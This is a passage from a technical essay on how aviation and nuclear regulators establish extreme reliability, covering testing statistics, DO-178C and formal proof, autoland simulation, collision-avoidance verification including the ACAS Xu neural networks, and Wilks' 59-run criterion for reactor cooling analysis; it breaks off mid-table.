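Reliability growth modelling projects forward the improvement seen as a program's bugs are fixed. Butler and Finelli applied it to data from six experimental programs and found that the last bug that had to be fixed to reach the required reliability would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 over six stages of debugging. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these probabilities and extended it to about 3 × 10^-15 per input,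 the level needed by a system reading ten inputs a second. The line reached that level after 23 bugs, and finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years. These estimates assume that the line stays straight far beyond the data, which nobody could check.

Testing takes less time for systems that act rarely. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure in testing falls to 1.3 years. This doesn't help with flight-control software, which reads its sensors ten times a second or more.

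Computers have become much cheaper since 1993. If 10,000 emulators each ran the software a hundred times faster than real time, they would complete three billion hours in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini returned to their paper in a newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), and accepted that emulators had made very long tests feasible. They added that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the program that checks the answers makes mistakes. Such tests also require simulated flight conditions, so the result depends on the world model.

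### Three versions and a vote

If two hardware channels can reach 10^-10 together, several programs might do the same. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, the aircraft runs all of them, and a voter takes the majority answer. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, two or more fail together on about 3 in 10^12 inputs. At one input a second, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about 10^-8, and each version needs only modest testing.

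Without independence, the same test results show only that the chance of a system failure in that hour is somewhere between zero and about 1 in 100, by Butler and Finelli's reckoning. The upper limit is really about half that, because the system fails only if at least two versions fail on the same input. Since any two versions failing together causes a system failure, showing that the system fails less than once in a billion hours requires showing that each pair fails together less often than that, which takes as long a test as before.

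A feasible amount of testing also cannot establish that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. Independence would make the system's failure rate 3 × 10^-10 per hour. If coincident failures actually occurred at 10^-7 per hour, a hundred-year test would still have about a 92% chance of producing none, and a tester who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

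Experiments on less reliable software suggest that the assumption of independent failures is false. Knight and Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli report that the experimenters rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, and that later experiments had similar results.

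Littlewood and Strigini point out that different versions can fail together even if the teams don't copy one another's mistakes, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose each version fails on 0.1% of inputs overall, but all the failures fall on the hardest 1%, where each version fails one time in ten. If two versions fail independently on any given input, they fail together on 0.01% of all inputs, a hundred times the 0.0001% obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates. Using different versions still improves reliability, but by much less than that multiplication suggests.

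Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments could never show that one design method is better than another at this level of reliability, so the choice between running several versions of the software and formally verifying it would have to rest on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments. They did not claim that proof avoids this problem.

### An even chance of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini approached the question from the other side and asked what a tester may believe after a test with no failures. Let λ be the unknown failure rate per hour, so that the chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt). Suppose the software has run for t₀ hours without failing. A tester who began by treating all values of λ as equally likely now has the density t₀ · e^(−λt₀). The chance of surviving another t hours is the average of e^(−λt) under that density:

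∫ e^(−λt) · t₀ · e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t), with the integral running from 0 to infinity.

By this formula, software that has run for t₀ hours without a failure has a 50% chance of surviving another t₀ hours. Bishop and Bloomfield compared this 50% with their own figure of 75%. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another million is 0.1%. To have an even chance of surviving a billion hours, the software must first run for a billion hours without a failure.

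The result depends on the prior, which Littlewood and Strigini describe as a special kind of complete ignorance. The prior gives a failure rate between 1,000 and 1,001 per hour as much weight as a rate between 0 and 1. The weights add up to infinity, so before the test the prior is not a probability distribution.

Other priors change the answer less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini use a family of priors with two parameters, a and b, for which the chance of surviving another t hours is

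((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a.

The flat prior has a = 1 and b = 0. Setting a to 1/2 favours low failure rates and raises the chance that the software will run as long again without failing from 50% to 71%. That is still far too low to support a 10^-9 claim after a few thousand hours of testing. A large b makes a bigger difference because it has the same effect as b hours of failure-free running that nobody has observed. If a = 1 and the tester wants a 50% chance of a million more hours without failure after testing for only 1,000, b must be 999,000. In that case, 99.9% of the failure-free hours supporting the claim come from what the tester believed before the test.

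Such a belief needs its own evidence, and the usual candidate is the developer's record. Littlewood and Strigini treat each past project as one test run, with a uniform prior on the method's success rate. If all ten of a developer's past systems were ultra-reliable, the chance that the next one falls short is 1 in 12, by the same rule that gives a 1 in 301 chance of failure after 299 failure-free runs. This figure is optimistic, because it assumes that the eleventh project resembles the others and that somebody confirmed the first ten were ultra-reliable.

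### What DO-178C asks for instead

Regulators responded by leaving software out of the calculation. The FAA's circular separates failures, such as a component breaking, from errors, such as a mistake in the design. The probability limits apply to failures. For errors in complex systems, where exhaustive testing is impossible or impractical, the FAA accepts "development assurance", planned and systematic work to find and correct mistakes. This work must be more rigorous when a malfunction could have more severe consequences.

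The details for software are in DO-178C, an industry standard from late 2011 that the FAA recognises. It assigns each program a level based on the worst failure the program could cause or contribute to. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet and how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code.

| Worst effect | FAA limit for the failure, per flight hour | Software level | What tests must exercise in the code |
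|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10^-9 | A | Every condition in a decision, shown to affect the result on its own |
| Hazardous | 10^-7 | B | Every outcome of every decision |
| Major | 10^-5 | C | Every statement |
| Minor | 10^-3 | D | No requirement |
| No safety effect | None | E | No requirement |

A decision that depends on A and (B or C) has three conditions with eight possible combinations, and four well-chosen ones are enough for Level A coverage. The tests come from the requirements, and the coverage figure shows which code they have not reached. Under the previous edition, DO-178B, a Level A program had 66 objectives, according to *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a set of conference slides, and none of those objectives is a failure rate.

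The omission is deliberate. In an earlier edition, the committee explained that it had examined techniques for estimating the probability of errors left after verification and had found none reliable enough. DO-178C mentions methods that predict reliability from development data, such as the rate at which testers find defects, but gives no guidance on them. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's reason, that "currently available methods did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". The general industrial standard IEC 61508 does recommend probabilistic testing, most strongly for the safety validation of the most critical software, but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

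### Where a proof can replace a test

DO-178B mentioned formal methods only as an "alternate method", and applicants had to persuade the authority to accept them. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets applicants get credit for formal methods without first justifying them as an alternative, according to NASA's *DO 330 case studies*.

Under this credit, a formal analysis can replace manual reviews of requirements, design and source code, as well as tests that compare the program with its detailed requirements. Because the aircraft runs the compiled program, a developer who proves a property of the source code must also show that compilation preserves it. Moy, Ledinot and colleagues (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, report that Airbus and Dassault Aviation had both used the approach successfully and found it cost-effective. Airbus, for example, computes the most memory a program's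 stack can use and the longest time the program can take, whereas testing gives only the longest time observed.

The developer still has to test the compiled program on the flight computer, because a proof about code does not cover the wiring, the sensors' timing or a processor that behaves differently from its manual. Where a formal analysis covers only part of an objective, other verification has to cover the rest.

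DO-333 also counts an analysis as formal only if it is sound. A sound method "never asserts a property to be true when it is not true", according to the DO-333 text quoted in *Relation to safety standards*, a page by the analysis-tool maker AbsInt. A sampled confidence bound has an error rate, so it fails this definition and can't replace a proof under DO-333, whatever its confidence level. It would have to be submitted as test evidence, and DO-178C sets no failure rate for that evidence to support.

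### The objection that process gives no number either

Littlewood and Strigini found this arrangement unconvincing. They summarized the standard as requiring a very low failure probability and then, because nobody can prove the software meets that requirement, certifying it by some other, insufficient method. In 2011 they acknowledged that some people had called this summary a caricature, but still thought it reflected poorly on the profession that practitioners could not agree what reliability to infer from following a standard's recommended practices.

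In reply, some practitioners whom Littlewood and Strigini respected opposed assigning any probability to design faults. They thought such figures were infeasible, and that demanding them wasted effort and tempted people to deceive themselves. They wanted better engineering practice instead. Others used Littlewood and Strigini's own argument to defend the standard, saying the committee was right not to ask for 10^-9 if nobody could demonstrate it. NASA's Langley Research Center goes further on one of its pages, arguing that because 10^-9 is beyond measurement, developers must use formal methods as the most rigorous approach available.

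The practitioners are right that an invented figure of 10^-9 would be worse than no figure. But the first group wants better practices, and the standard already demands more work for more dangerous software. Both positions assume that the extra work makes accidents rarer, which is a claim about probability even if nobody states a number. Littlewood and Strigini complain that hardly anyone collects the evidence that would settle this claim, such as how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

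They suggest, more constructively, that good practice is evidence for the probability that the software is perfect rather than for any particular failure rate, because it aims to leave no faults at all. Such evidence can be very useful over a long operating life. A 90% chance that a program contains no catastrophic fault limits the chance of any such failure in the fleet's 10^8 hours to 10%, however often a faulty program would fail. A failure rate of 10^-9 per hour gives almost the same figure. A 90% chance of perfection can be justified without three billion hours of testing, though it still needs some evidence.

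The two claims are not equivalent, because the 10% does not limit how often a faulty program fails. At 10^-4 failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would probably have its first crash within days. Testing is good at excluding failure rates that high, since 30,000 hours without a failure give 95% confidence that the rate is below 10^-4. The evidence from practice and the evidence from testing therefore complement each other reasonably well.

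A fleet's service record is too short to show that its software meets the limit. If the whole fleet reached retirement after 10^8 hours without a catastrophic software failure, the record would support an upper bound of 3 × 10^-8 failures per hour at 95% confidence, which is thirty times the required limit.

### Machine learning

Neural networks fit DO-178C badly. The standard expects engineers to trace each piece of code back to a requirement, but a network's behaviour comes from numbers set during training. Engineers also learn little from counting executed statements, since in many networks a single input runs every line of code.

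EASA's concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in 2024, calls for applicants to provide quantifiable bounds on how far a trained model's performance carries over to data it has not seen. DO-178C never called for such bounds. They are statistical, so a sampled limit with an error rate has a recognised role here. A joint group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been working since 2019 on a development standard for machine learning in aircraft.

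Sampled confidence bounds are far from the limit of 10^-9 failures per hour. Suppose a network that recognises runways makes no mistake on a million fresh test images. At 95% confidence, its error rate is at most 3 × 10^-6 per image. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so the bound allows about one misread image every nine hours. The bound also assumes that the images are independent, but successive images from the same approach look much alike, and a million of them may come from only a few thousand landings.

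If the network's mistakes could be catastrophic, the designer has to add something to catch them, such as a conventional monitor that uses different sensors. If the monitor misses one error in a thousand, multiplying the two rates gives one undetected misreading in about 9,000 hours. That rate is still about 100,000 times the FAA's limit, unless most misreadings are harmless. The multiplication assumes that the fog, glare or worn runway markings that caused the network's errors don't make the monitor more likely to fail.

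## Automatic landing and collision avoidance: where aviation accepts simulation

Regulators accept random simulation as evidence of how reliably an aircraft can land itself. In fog too thick for pilots to see the runway, an autopilot follows radio beams or satellite signals down to touchdown. Nobody can write a formula for the chance that it lands in the wrong place, because that chance depends on the aerodynamics, weight, wind and guidance signal together. Manufacturers therefore simulate the landing many times and check the simulation against real flights.

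### The touchdown limits

EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) gives two acceptable probabilities for each kind of bad touchdown. One applies when all conditions vary as they would in service, and the other when the tester holds one condition at its worst value and lets the rest vary.

| Bad touchdown | All conditions vary | One condition at its worst |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 60 m past the start of the runway | 10^-6 | 10^-5 |
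| Too far along the runway | 10^-6 (beyond 823 m) | 10^-5 (beyond 914 m) |
| Outer wheels more than 21 m from the centreline | 10^-6 | 10^-5 |
| Load above the structural limit | 10^-6 | 10^-5 |
| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 10^-7 | 10^-6 |

The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, which replaced its circular AC 120-28D, has the same limits for normal conditions. These limits are far looser than 10^-9 because a bad touchdown is not necessarily a crash. On a 45-metre runway, wheels 21 metres from the centreline are still about 1.5 metres from the edge. Equipment malfunctions fall under the stricter rule, so any that could prevent a safe landing without warning the pilots must be extremely improbable.

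The right-hand column of the table, like the compromise for the DNA synthesiser, combines a worst case for one part of the problem with sampling for the rest. The FAA goes further for satellite guidance. For any navigation error that a satellite fault could cause, the chance of landing short must stay below 10^-5 while the other conditions vary at random. The manufacturer can't rely on such faults being rare, though it may count the chance that the ground station detects them.

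### Reaching one in a million

By the zero-failure rule, a limit of 10^-6 requires about three million simulated landings without a bad one. A hundred processors could run these in less than nine hours if each landing took one second to simulate. An autopilot whose true rate of bad landings is 2 × 10^-7, one fifth of the limit, would pass only 55% of the time.

Three million simulated landings are impractical when a person has to fly each one. This is the case for systems that leave the pilot in control and show guidance on a transparent display in front of the windscreen. These systems have to meet the same touchdown limits as an autopilot, but the FAA says they typically need at least 1,000 simulated landings and 100 real ones. If all 1,000 simulated landings succeed, that gives 95% confidence only that the failure rate is at most 3 × 10^-3, which is 3,000 times the permitted rate. Showing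 that a system meets the permitted rate therefore also requires an assumption about how the results are distributed.

Suppose that touchdown points average 400 metres from the start of the runway, with a standard deviation of 60 metres, and that a landing is short if it touches down less than 60 metres from the start. That threshold is 5.7 standard deviations below the average. If the points follow a normal distribution, the chance of landing short is about 7 × 10^-9, well below the permitted probability. A thousand landings are enough to estimate the standard deviation to within about 4%, so the result looks secure.

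But it depends entirely on the normal distribution. Suppose that one landing in 1,000 meets gusts that triple the standard deviation to 180 metres. The chance of landing short then rises to about 3 × 10^-5, thirty times the limit. A sample of 1,000 landings has a 37% chance of including no gusty landing and a 97% chance of including no short one. Three million simulated landings would include about 90 short ones, if the wind model includes the gusts.

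A method called subset simulation makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The tester simulates 1,000 landings, keeps the 100 that came closest to landing short, and makes small random changes to their winds and other conditions to generate 1,000 more landings that are at least as bad. Each round reaches events about ten times rarer, so six rounds reach one in a million with about 6,000 landings instead of three million. However, the landings in later rounds are variations of earlier ones, so they are not independent and the simple formulas for confidence limits no longer apply. The method can also miss a kind of bad landing that looks nothing like the worst ones in the first round.

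Regulators also accept tests that give no useful bound on a probability. Where wind is the most critical factor for a head-up display system, EASA accepts 80 simulated approaches at the wind limits, with wind from eight directions, if the pilots abandon no more than 20% of them. Even if all 80 succeeded, they would show only that the failure rate is below 3.7% at 95% confidence. The test checks that performance does not drop sharply at the edge of the permitted conditions.

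### Checking the simulator against the aircraft

Both regulators require flight tests, and EASA says programmes of 100 landings are typical. That is far too few landings to establish a rate of 10^-6, but the tests are meant to check the world model.

Engineers compare recordings of each flight with the simulator's prediction for the same conditions. The FAA asks whether the simulator correctly reproduces the extra lift near the ground, the engines, the landing gear and how the nose comes down. A manufacturer can support its case by showing that the simulated motion matches the recorded motion second by second, and that simulated and real touchdowns scatter over the runway in the same way.

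The flights should also reach the edge of the conditions that the simulation covers, including the full steady wind that the manufacturer wants approved. That is typically at least a 25-knot headwind, a 15-knot crosswind and a 10-knot tailwind. If winds that strong don't occur during testing, at least four landings at 80% of the limit may be enough, so long as the system still performs well near the limit.

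For high airports, the rules limit how far simulation may extrapolate beyond test flights. Test landings at 1,000 feet above sea level can support approval up to 6,000 feet, and landings at 5,000 feet can support approval up to 8,000. The allowance shrinks at higher airports, and approval for 11,000 feet requires real landings at that elevation.

The result also depends on the model of the guidance signal. *GBAS based autoland system* adapts a flight-tested landing system from DLR, the German aerospace centre, to satellite guidance and repeats the Monte Carlo simulations done for the original version, which used radio beams. Initial results suggested that the system would meet EASA's criteria more easily with satellite guidance, if the new model described the satellite errors correctly.

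Automatic landing is a good setting for sampled evidence. Engineers know the physics of an aircraft near a runway well, and they can measure real aircraft there as often as they like. The simulated winds come from a model that the regulator publishes or accepts, and no adversary chooses the real winds to exploit the autopilot's weaknesses. The approval covers only the conditions that the evidence covers, because the manufacturer must write any limits on wind, airport height or runway conditions into the aircraft's flight manual. This limits distribution shift, since pilots are not supposed to use the system in conditions that nobody simulated.

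### Simulated encounters between aircraft

Collision avoidance is harder to model because it involves another aircraft and two sets of pilots. Large commercial aircraft carry TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The FAA began developing a successor, ACAS X, to handle heavier air traffic.

ACAS X chooses its advice from a large table. Engineers modelled an encounter as a sequence of random moves, with a large penalty for a near mid-air collision (two aircraft within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically) and a small one for disturbing the pilot. A computer then worked backwards to find the advice with the best average score in each situation. The table therefore already comes from a probabilistic world model, but its designers still had to find out how it would perform in real traffic.

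Analysts test collision avoidance systems with an encounter model. They build it from radar recordings of aircraft that came close to one another, measuring how often each combination of speed, turn and climb occurs and how these change from moment to moment. A computer generates new encounters with the same statistics and simulates each one with and without the system. The risk ratio is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it.

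Simulating encounters takes far fewer runs than simulating ordinary flights, because every run starts with two aircraft already close together. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that certification work has used as many as 1.5 million simulated encounters. If 1% of those ended in a near mid-air collision without the system and 0.1% with it, the risk ratio would be 0.1. The ratio would be known to within about 5% either way at 95% confidence, from counts of 15,000 and 1,500 near collisions.

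The ratio is an average over the traffic in the radar data. It can hide encounters that the system's advice made unsafe, although a simulation can count those separately. Simulation can also miss rare faults. A fault that appears in one encounter in ten million has an 86% chance of never appearing in 1.5 million runs.

### Where advice is provably safe

The FAA also had ACAS X analysed by proof. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, could not verify the table directly, because it divides the possible situations into 29,212,664 regions. Instead, they worked out where each piece of advice would be safe and compared the result with what ACAS X advises.

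Suppose two aircraft fly level at the same height, head-on, closing at 500 knots. ACAS X advises one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards with at least a quarter of the force of gravity. At that minimum, the aircraft reaches the advised rate in about 3.1 seconds, after climbing 39 feet. After t seconds, it has climbed at least 25t − 39 feet. It must be more than 100 feet higher by the time the other aircraft is within 500 feet horizontally, and climbing that far takes about 5.6 seconds. The advice is therefore safe if the aircraft are more than about 5,200 feet apart when the climb begins. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before reacting, the distance rises to about 9,400 feet.

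Jeannin and colleagues derived safe regions for general speeds and accelerations and checked the proof with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions. The theorem covers every way a pilot could follow the advice, including climbing faster than requested. If every piece of advice lies inside its safe region, no near mid-air collision can occur in the model.

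When they compared these regions with an actual version of ACAS X, they found cases where its advice conflicted with the theorem. A pilot who followed the advice in such a case could still come too close to the other aircraft. A collision would not be certain, because ACAS X can change its advice a few seconds later, so they also proved larger regions in which the first advice may be unsafe on its own but later advice can still correct it. Some conflicts may also reflect a deliberate choice, since pilots would lose trust in a system that warned them at every slight risk.

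The proof assumes that both aircraft fly straight when seen from above, that the other aircraft climbs or descends at a constant rate, and that the pilot obeys within five seconds, or three for some urgent advice. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen after TCAS and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. An encounter simulation can include pilots who respond late or not at all, as often as the analysts think realistic, but the theorem does not apply to those cases.

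Later proofs changed some of this. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treated the encounter as a game. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) showed how to carry the proof of the original safety theorem over to an explicit formula for the safe region that no longer refers to every future moment.

### Proofs about a neural network

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, advises turning left or right. Its table needed more than 2 gigabytes of memory, a lot for certified aircraft equipment, so engineers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it in less than 3 megabytes. Initial results suggested that this did not compromise safety. But the networks also give advice at every point between their training examples, and Katz and colleagues argued that simulated encounters could not rule out faulty behaviour there.

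Each network has 300 ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If each ReLU is fixed to either pass its input on or output zero, the network becomes a set of linear equations. A standard method called simplex can then check whether any input breaks a given rule. But 300 ReLUs have 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations of states.

Reluplex avoids trying most of them. It lets a ReLU's input and output disagree temporarily and repairs the disagreements as it searches. It splits the problem and tries both states of a ReLU only after that ReLU has needed repair five times. It also calculates limits on each ReLU's input, which often show that only one state is possible. After splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, these limits often determined the states of all the others.

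| Rule (number in the paper) | Networks checked | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A distant, much slower intruder keeps the score for "no action" below a threshold (1) | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "no action" never gets the worst score (2) | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
| With an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "no action" (3 and 4) | 42 for each | All proved | 11 hours |
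| A near intruder from the left gets "strong right" (5) | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| With a large height difference, there is never a strong turn (7) | 1 | Unfinished | not given |
| With a large height difference after "weak left", the advice is "no action" or "weak left" (8) | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |
| Three other checks for consistent advice (6, 9 and 10) | 1 for each | All proved | 83 hours |

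Of 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof, 36 ended in a counterexample and 5 ran out of time. Nearly all the counterexamples concerned rule 2. They arose because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, and may still advise a turn when the intruder is distant if their last advice was a turn. The engineers decided that this behaviour was acceptable, so the specification had been too strict. The counterexample to rule 8 showed a genuine error in the network, which simulation had also revealed, and the engineers planned to retrain the network.

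Neural-network verification has advanced since these 2017 results. Many later verifiers calculate limits on each layer's output and split the problem only where those limits don't settle it. The ACAS Xu networks have become a standard test for them. Researchers are still extending Reluplex, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts it to the convolutional networks common in image recognition, citing the ACAS Xu results as evidence that the method could work on real networks. Progress has been greatest on rules about what a network does with a limited set of inputs, but a safety guarantee for an AI system needs a rule about what then happens in the world.

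### When rounding breaks a proof

Computers round numbers as they calculate, and most neural-network verifiers ignore this or control it only roughly. Reluplex checked its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and recalculated if the error was above 10^-6. Its developers, Katz and colleagues, acknowledged that these checks increased confidence in the results but did not guarantee them.

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that an attacker can use the gap. They trained image classifiers on handwritten digits and small photographs, and used the verifier MIPVerify to prove that no small change to certain images would alter the classification. To break a proof, they darkened an image until the verifier only just accepted it. They then found the permitted change that brought the network closest to an error, and added random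 adjustments of about two parts in ten million until rounding changed the classification.

They tried this on 32 images from each of the two collections, with five ways of running the network, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of them, they found a misclassified image that the verifier had ruled out. The fastest method, which also rounds most heavily, failed in 32 of its 64 cases.

Such images lie at the edge of the verified region, where random testing would hardly ever find them, so they matter mainly when there is an attacker. But a verifier with this flaw is not sound, and its results would not qualify as formal analysis under DO-333. It is also worse than a sampled confidence bound in one respect, because nobody knows how often it is wrong.

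Verifying a slightly larger set of input changes than necessary would leave a safety margin for rounding error, but Jia and Rinard rejected this method because nobody has proved how large the error can get, and an attacker who supplies the network can make it larger. Verifying in exact arithmetic would work only if the network also ran in exact arithmetic, which would probably be too slow. A verifier can round every step in the cautious direction, but the result then holds only for one particular way of running the network.

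Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, proposed a simpler solution for ACAS Xu, which is to round the inputs to a fixed grid before they reach the network and then run the network on every point of the grid. Each ACAS Xu network has only five inputs. If each input took 100 values, there would be 10^10 combinations, which a graphics processor could work through in about 17 minutes at ten million a second. Because the test covers every input the network can receive, it has no error rate. If the test runs the same program on the same kind of hardware as the aircraft, its rounding errors are the ones that will occur in flight.

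### Collisions the rules did not exclude

Even a proof of all ten ACAS Xu rules would not show that the aircraft avoids collisions. The rules concern one piece of advice at a time, but a collision depends on how the aircraft moves after each turn and what the network advises next.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the whole sequence. They rounded the positions, speeds and headings of the two aircraft to a grid, then worked backwards one second at a time from every possible near mid-air collision, keeping only the earlier positions from which the networks would have given the advice that led there. If a search reached a starting point where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 kilometres) apart, they had found a path to a collision. If every search ran out of earlier positions before reaching such a point, the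 rounded system was safe.

The assumptions favored the system, with perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. The search still found paths to collisions. Making the grid finer eventually produced examples in which the original networks, without any rounding, also failed.

The backward search finds such paths however rarely they occur in traffic. Random encounters include them only by chance, which may be why the early results for the networks looked good. But the search doesn't measure how often an aircraft would meet one of these situations, so it can't show whether the networks are more or less dangerous than the table they replaced. That comparison requires an encounter model, as does any estimate of what happens when the intruder turns or the sensors are wrong.

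Bak and Tran did prove the rounded system safe under stricter assumptions about the speed of the aircraft carrying it. An operator could meet those assumptions by flying only at the speeds they allow, much as pilots keep an automatic landing within its approved wind limits. The proof would still not cover an intruding aircraft that turns.

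## Reactor cooling analysis: 59 computer runs as evidence

Nuclear regulators accept an analysis of a severe loss-of-coolant accident that rests on as few as 59 computer runs, far fewer than the three million simulated landings that can support the approval of an automatic landing system. Most power reactors use ordinary water to cool the fuel, which is uranium oxide pellets inside thin metal tubes called cladding. If a pipe breaks and water escapes faster than the normal pumps can replace it, the reactor shuts down, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, so an emergency system has to pump in more water before the cladding fails.

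### The temperature limit and the 1988 change

The US federal regulation 10 CFR 50.46, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, requires plant owners to calculate how the emergency system would perform after pipe breaks of many sizes and locations, up to the largest pipe breaking clean through. The calculated cladding temperature must not exceed 2,200 °F (1,204 °C). Steam must not oxidise more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point, and the hydrogen from this reaction must stay below 1% of the amount that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must also keep a shape that water can cool, and cooling must continue for as long as the decay heat requires it.

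When the rule took effect in 1974, its Appendix K specified which pessimistic assumptions engineers were to use. Later research showed that real temperatures would be much lower than calculations based on them suggested. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in RG 1.157, *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), this pessimism restricted how some plants could operate and diverted engineers to analyses whose assumptions they knew to be unphysical.

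In September 1988 the NRC therefore gave owners a choice between Appendix K and a realistic calculation. Owners who choose the realistic calculation must estimate its uncertainty and show "a high level of probability" that the results stay within the limits. *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins*, by Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, describes a method for doing this. The method also includes checking whether a computer code suits the accident and a full-size plant.

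The guide interprets "high" as 95%, mainly because NRC staff had already accepted that figure elsewhere in the analysis of reactor cooling. Like the 10^-9 limit for aircraft, the figure did not come from a study of what testing could demonstrate. The guide also does not require a confidence level. An analyst who can justify a normal distribution may add two standard deviations to the average temperature, which gives the 97.7th percentile. The margin over the 95th allows for doubt about the distribution.

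### Why 59 runs

The second 95 in the "95/95" criterion comes from the statistician Samuel Wilks, who published his method in 1941. Each run of the computer code draws the uncertain inputs at random, such as the reactor's initial power and the performance of its pumps, and calculates the peak cladding temperature. Let T be the 95th percentile, the temperature that 95% of all possible runs stay below. The chance that n independent runs all stay below T is 0.95^n, so the highest of them exceeds T with probability

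1 − 0.95^n.

The confidence is 0.949 with 58 runs and 0.952 with 59. If the highest of 59 runs is below 2,200 °F, the analyst can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible runs are also below that temperature. The zero-failure rule also requires 59 runs when ε and δ are both 0.05.

The formula does not depend on the number of uncertain inputs or the shape of the temperature distribution. *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, attributes the method's popularity in the nuclear industry to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulations. *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion* (Kloos and Pointner, 2016) describes a similar requirement in Germany, that the temperature stay within a limit of 1,200 °C with 95% probability at a stated confidence level.

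A sample of 59 runs gives a crude estimate of the 95th percentile. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, compared the estimate with a distribution whose true 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the average. The 59-run estimate was on average 2.313 standard deviations above, which is 41% too far. If a plant's calculated temperatures averaged 1,700 °F with a standard deviation of 150 °F, for example, the true 95th percentile would be 1,947 °F. The guide's two standard deviations would give 2,000 °F, and the highest of 59 runs would be about 2,047 °F on average.

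More runs allow the analyst to discard the most extreme results. The second-highest of 93 runs and the third-highest of 124 are also 95/95 limits. They make it easier for a good plant to pass:

| Temperature compared with the limit | Chance of passing if 5% of possible runs exceed the limit | Chance of passing if 1% do |
|---|---|---|
| Highest of 59 runs | 4.8% | 55% |
| Second-highest of 93 runs | 5.0% | 76% |
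| Third-highest of 124 runs | 5.0% | 87% |

*Rank statistics and bootstrap*, a French study of a loss-of-coolant experiment, notes that analysts adopted the few-run method in the 1990s because computing power was scarce. It recommends hundreds of runs now that computing power is plentiful.

### Three limits at once

Each run also calculates oxidation and hydrogen production. The highest of 59 values is a 95/95 limit for any one of the three results, but more than 5% of possible accidents may exceed at least one of the three limits, because the hottest accident need not be the one that produces the most hydrogen. Abraham Wald extended Wilks's method to several quantities in 1943, and Guba, Makai and Pál (2003) reworked it for reactor safety in *Statistical aspects of best estimate method*, as the patent *Sequential embedding statistical analysis for multidimensional tolerance limits* describes.

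The analyst takes the highest temperature as the first limit and sets that run aside. The highest oxidation among the remaining runs becomes the second limit, and after setting that run aside too, the analyst takes the highest hydrogen figure as the third. Each limit cuts off, on average, a share 1/(n + 1) of all possible accidents. The confidence that the three together cut off no more than 5% is

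1 − [0.95^n + n · 0.05 · 0.95^(n − 1) + (n(n − 1)/2) · 0.05² · 0.95^(n − 2)],

which is the same as for the third-highest value of a single result. It is 0.949 for 123 runs and 0.950 for 124, so the usual treatment needs 124.

An analyst who only wants to know whether the plant meets the regulation needs 59 runs. Each run either satisfies all three limits or does not, so if all 59 do, the zero-failure rule covers the three limits jointly. The extra 65 runs are needed only to produce three separate figures that remain valid whatever the limits are. Under the guide, an owner who shows that meeting the temperature limit also ensures the other two are met may not need to treat them separately, because oxidation and hydrogen depend strongly on temperature.

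### Why a 5% chance is tolerable

A 5% chance of breaking a safety limit, known only with 95% confidence, is acceptable here because it applies only after a large pipe has broken, and because other protection remains if the cladding gets too hot. The same risk would be unacceptable for an aircraft's flight controls. The following chain of probabilities is illustrative. In its July 2026 proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the NRC puts the frequency of the largest breaks on the order of 10^-5 a year. The last two probabilities are assumptions.

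| Event | Probability | Combined frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| A very large pipe breaks | 10^-5 per year | 10^-5 |
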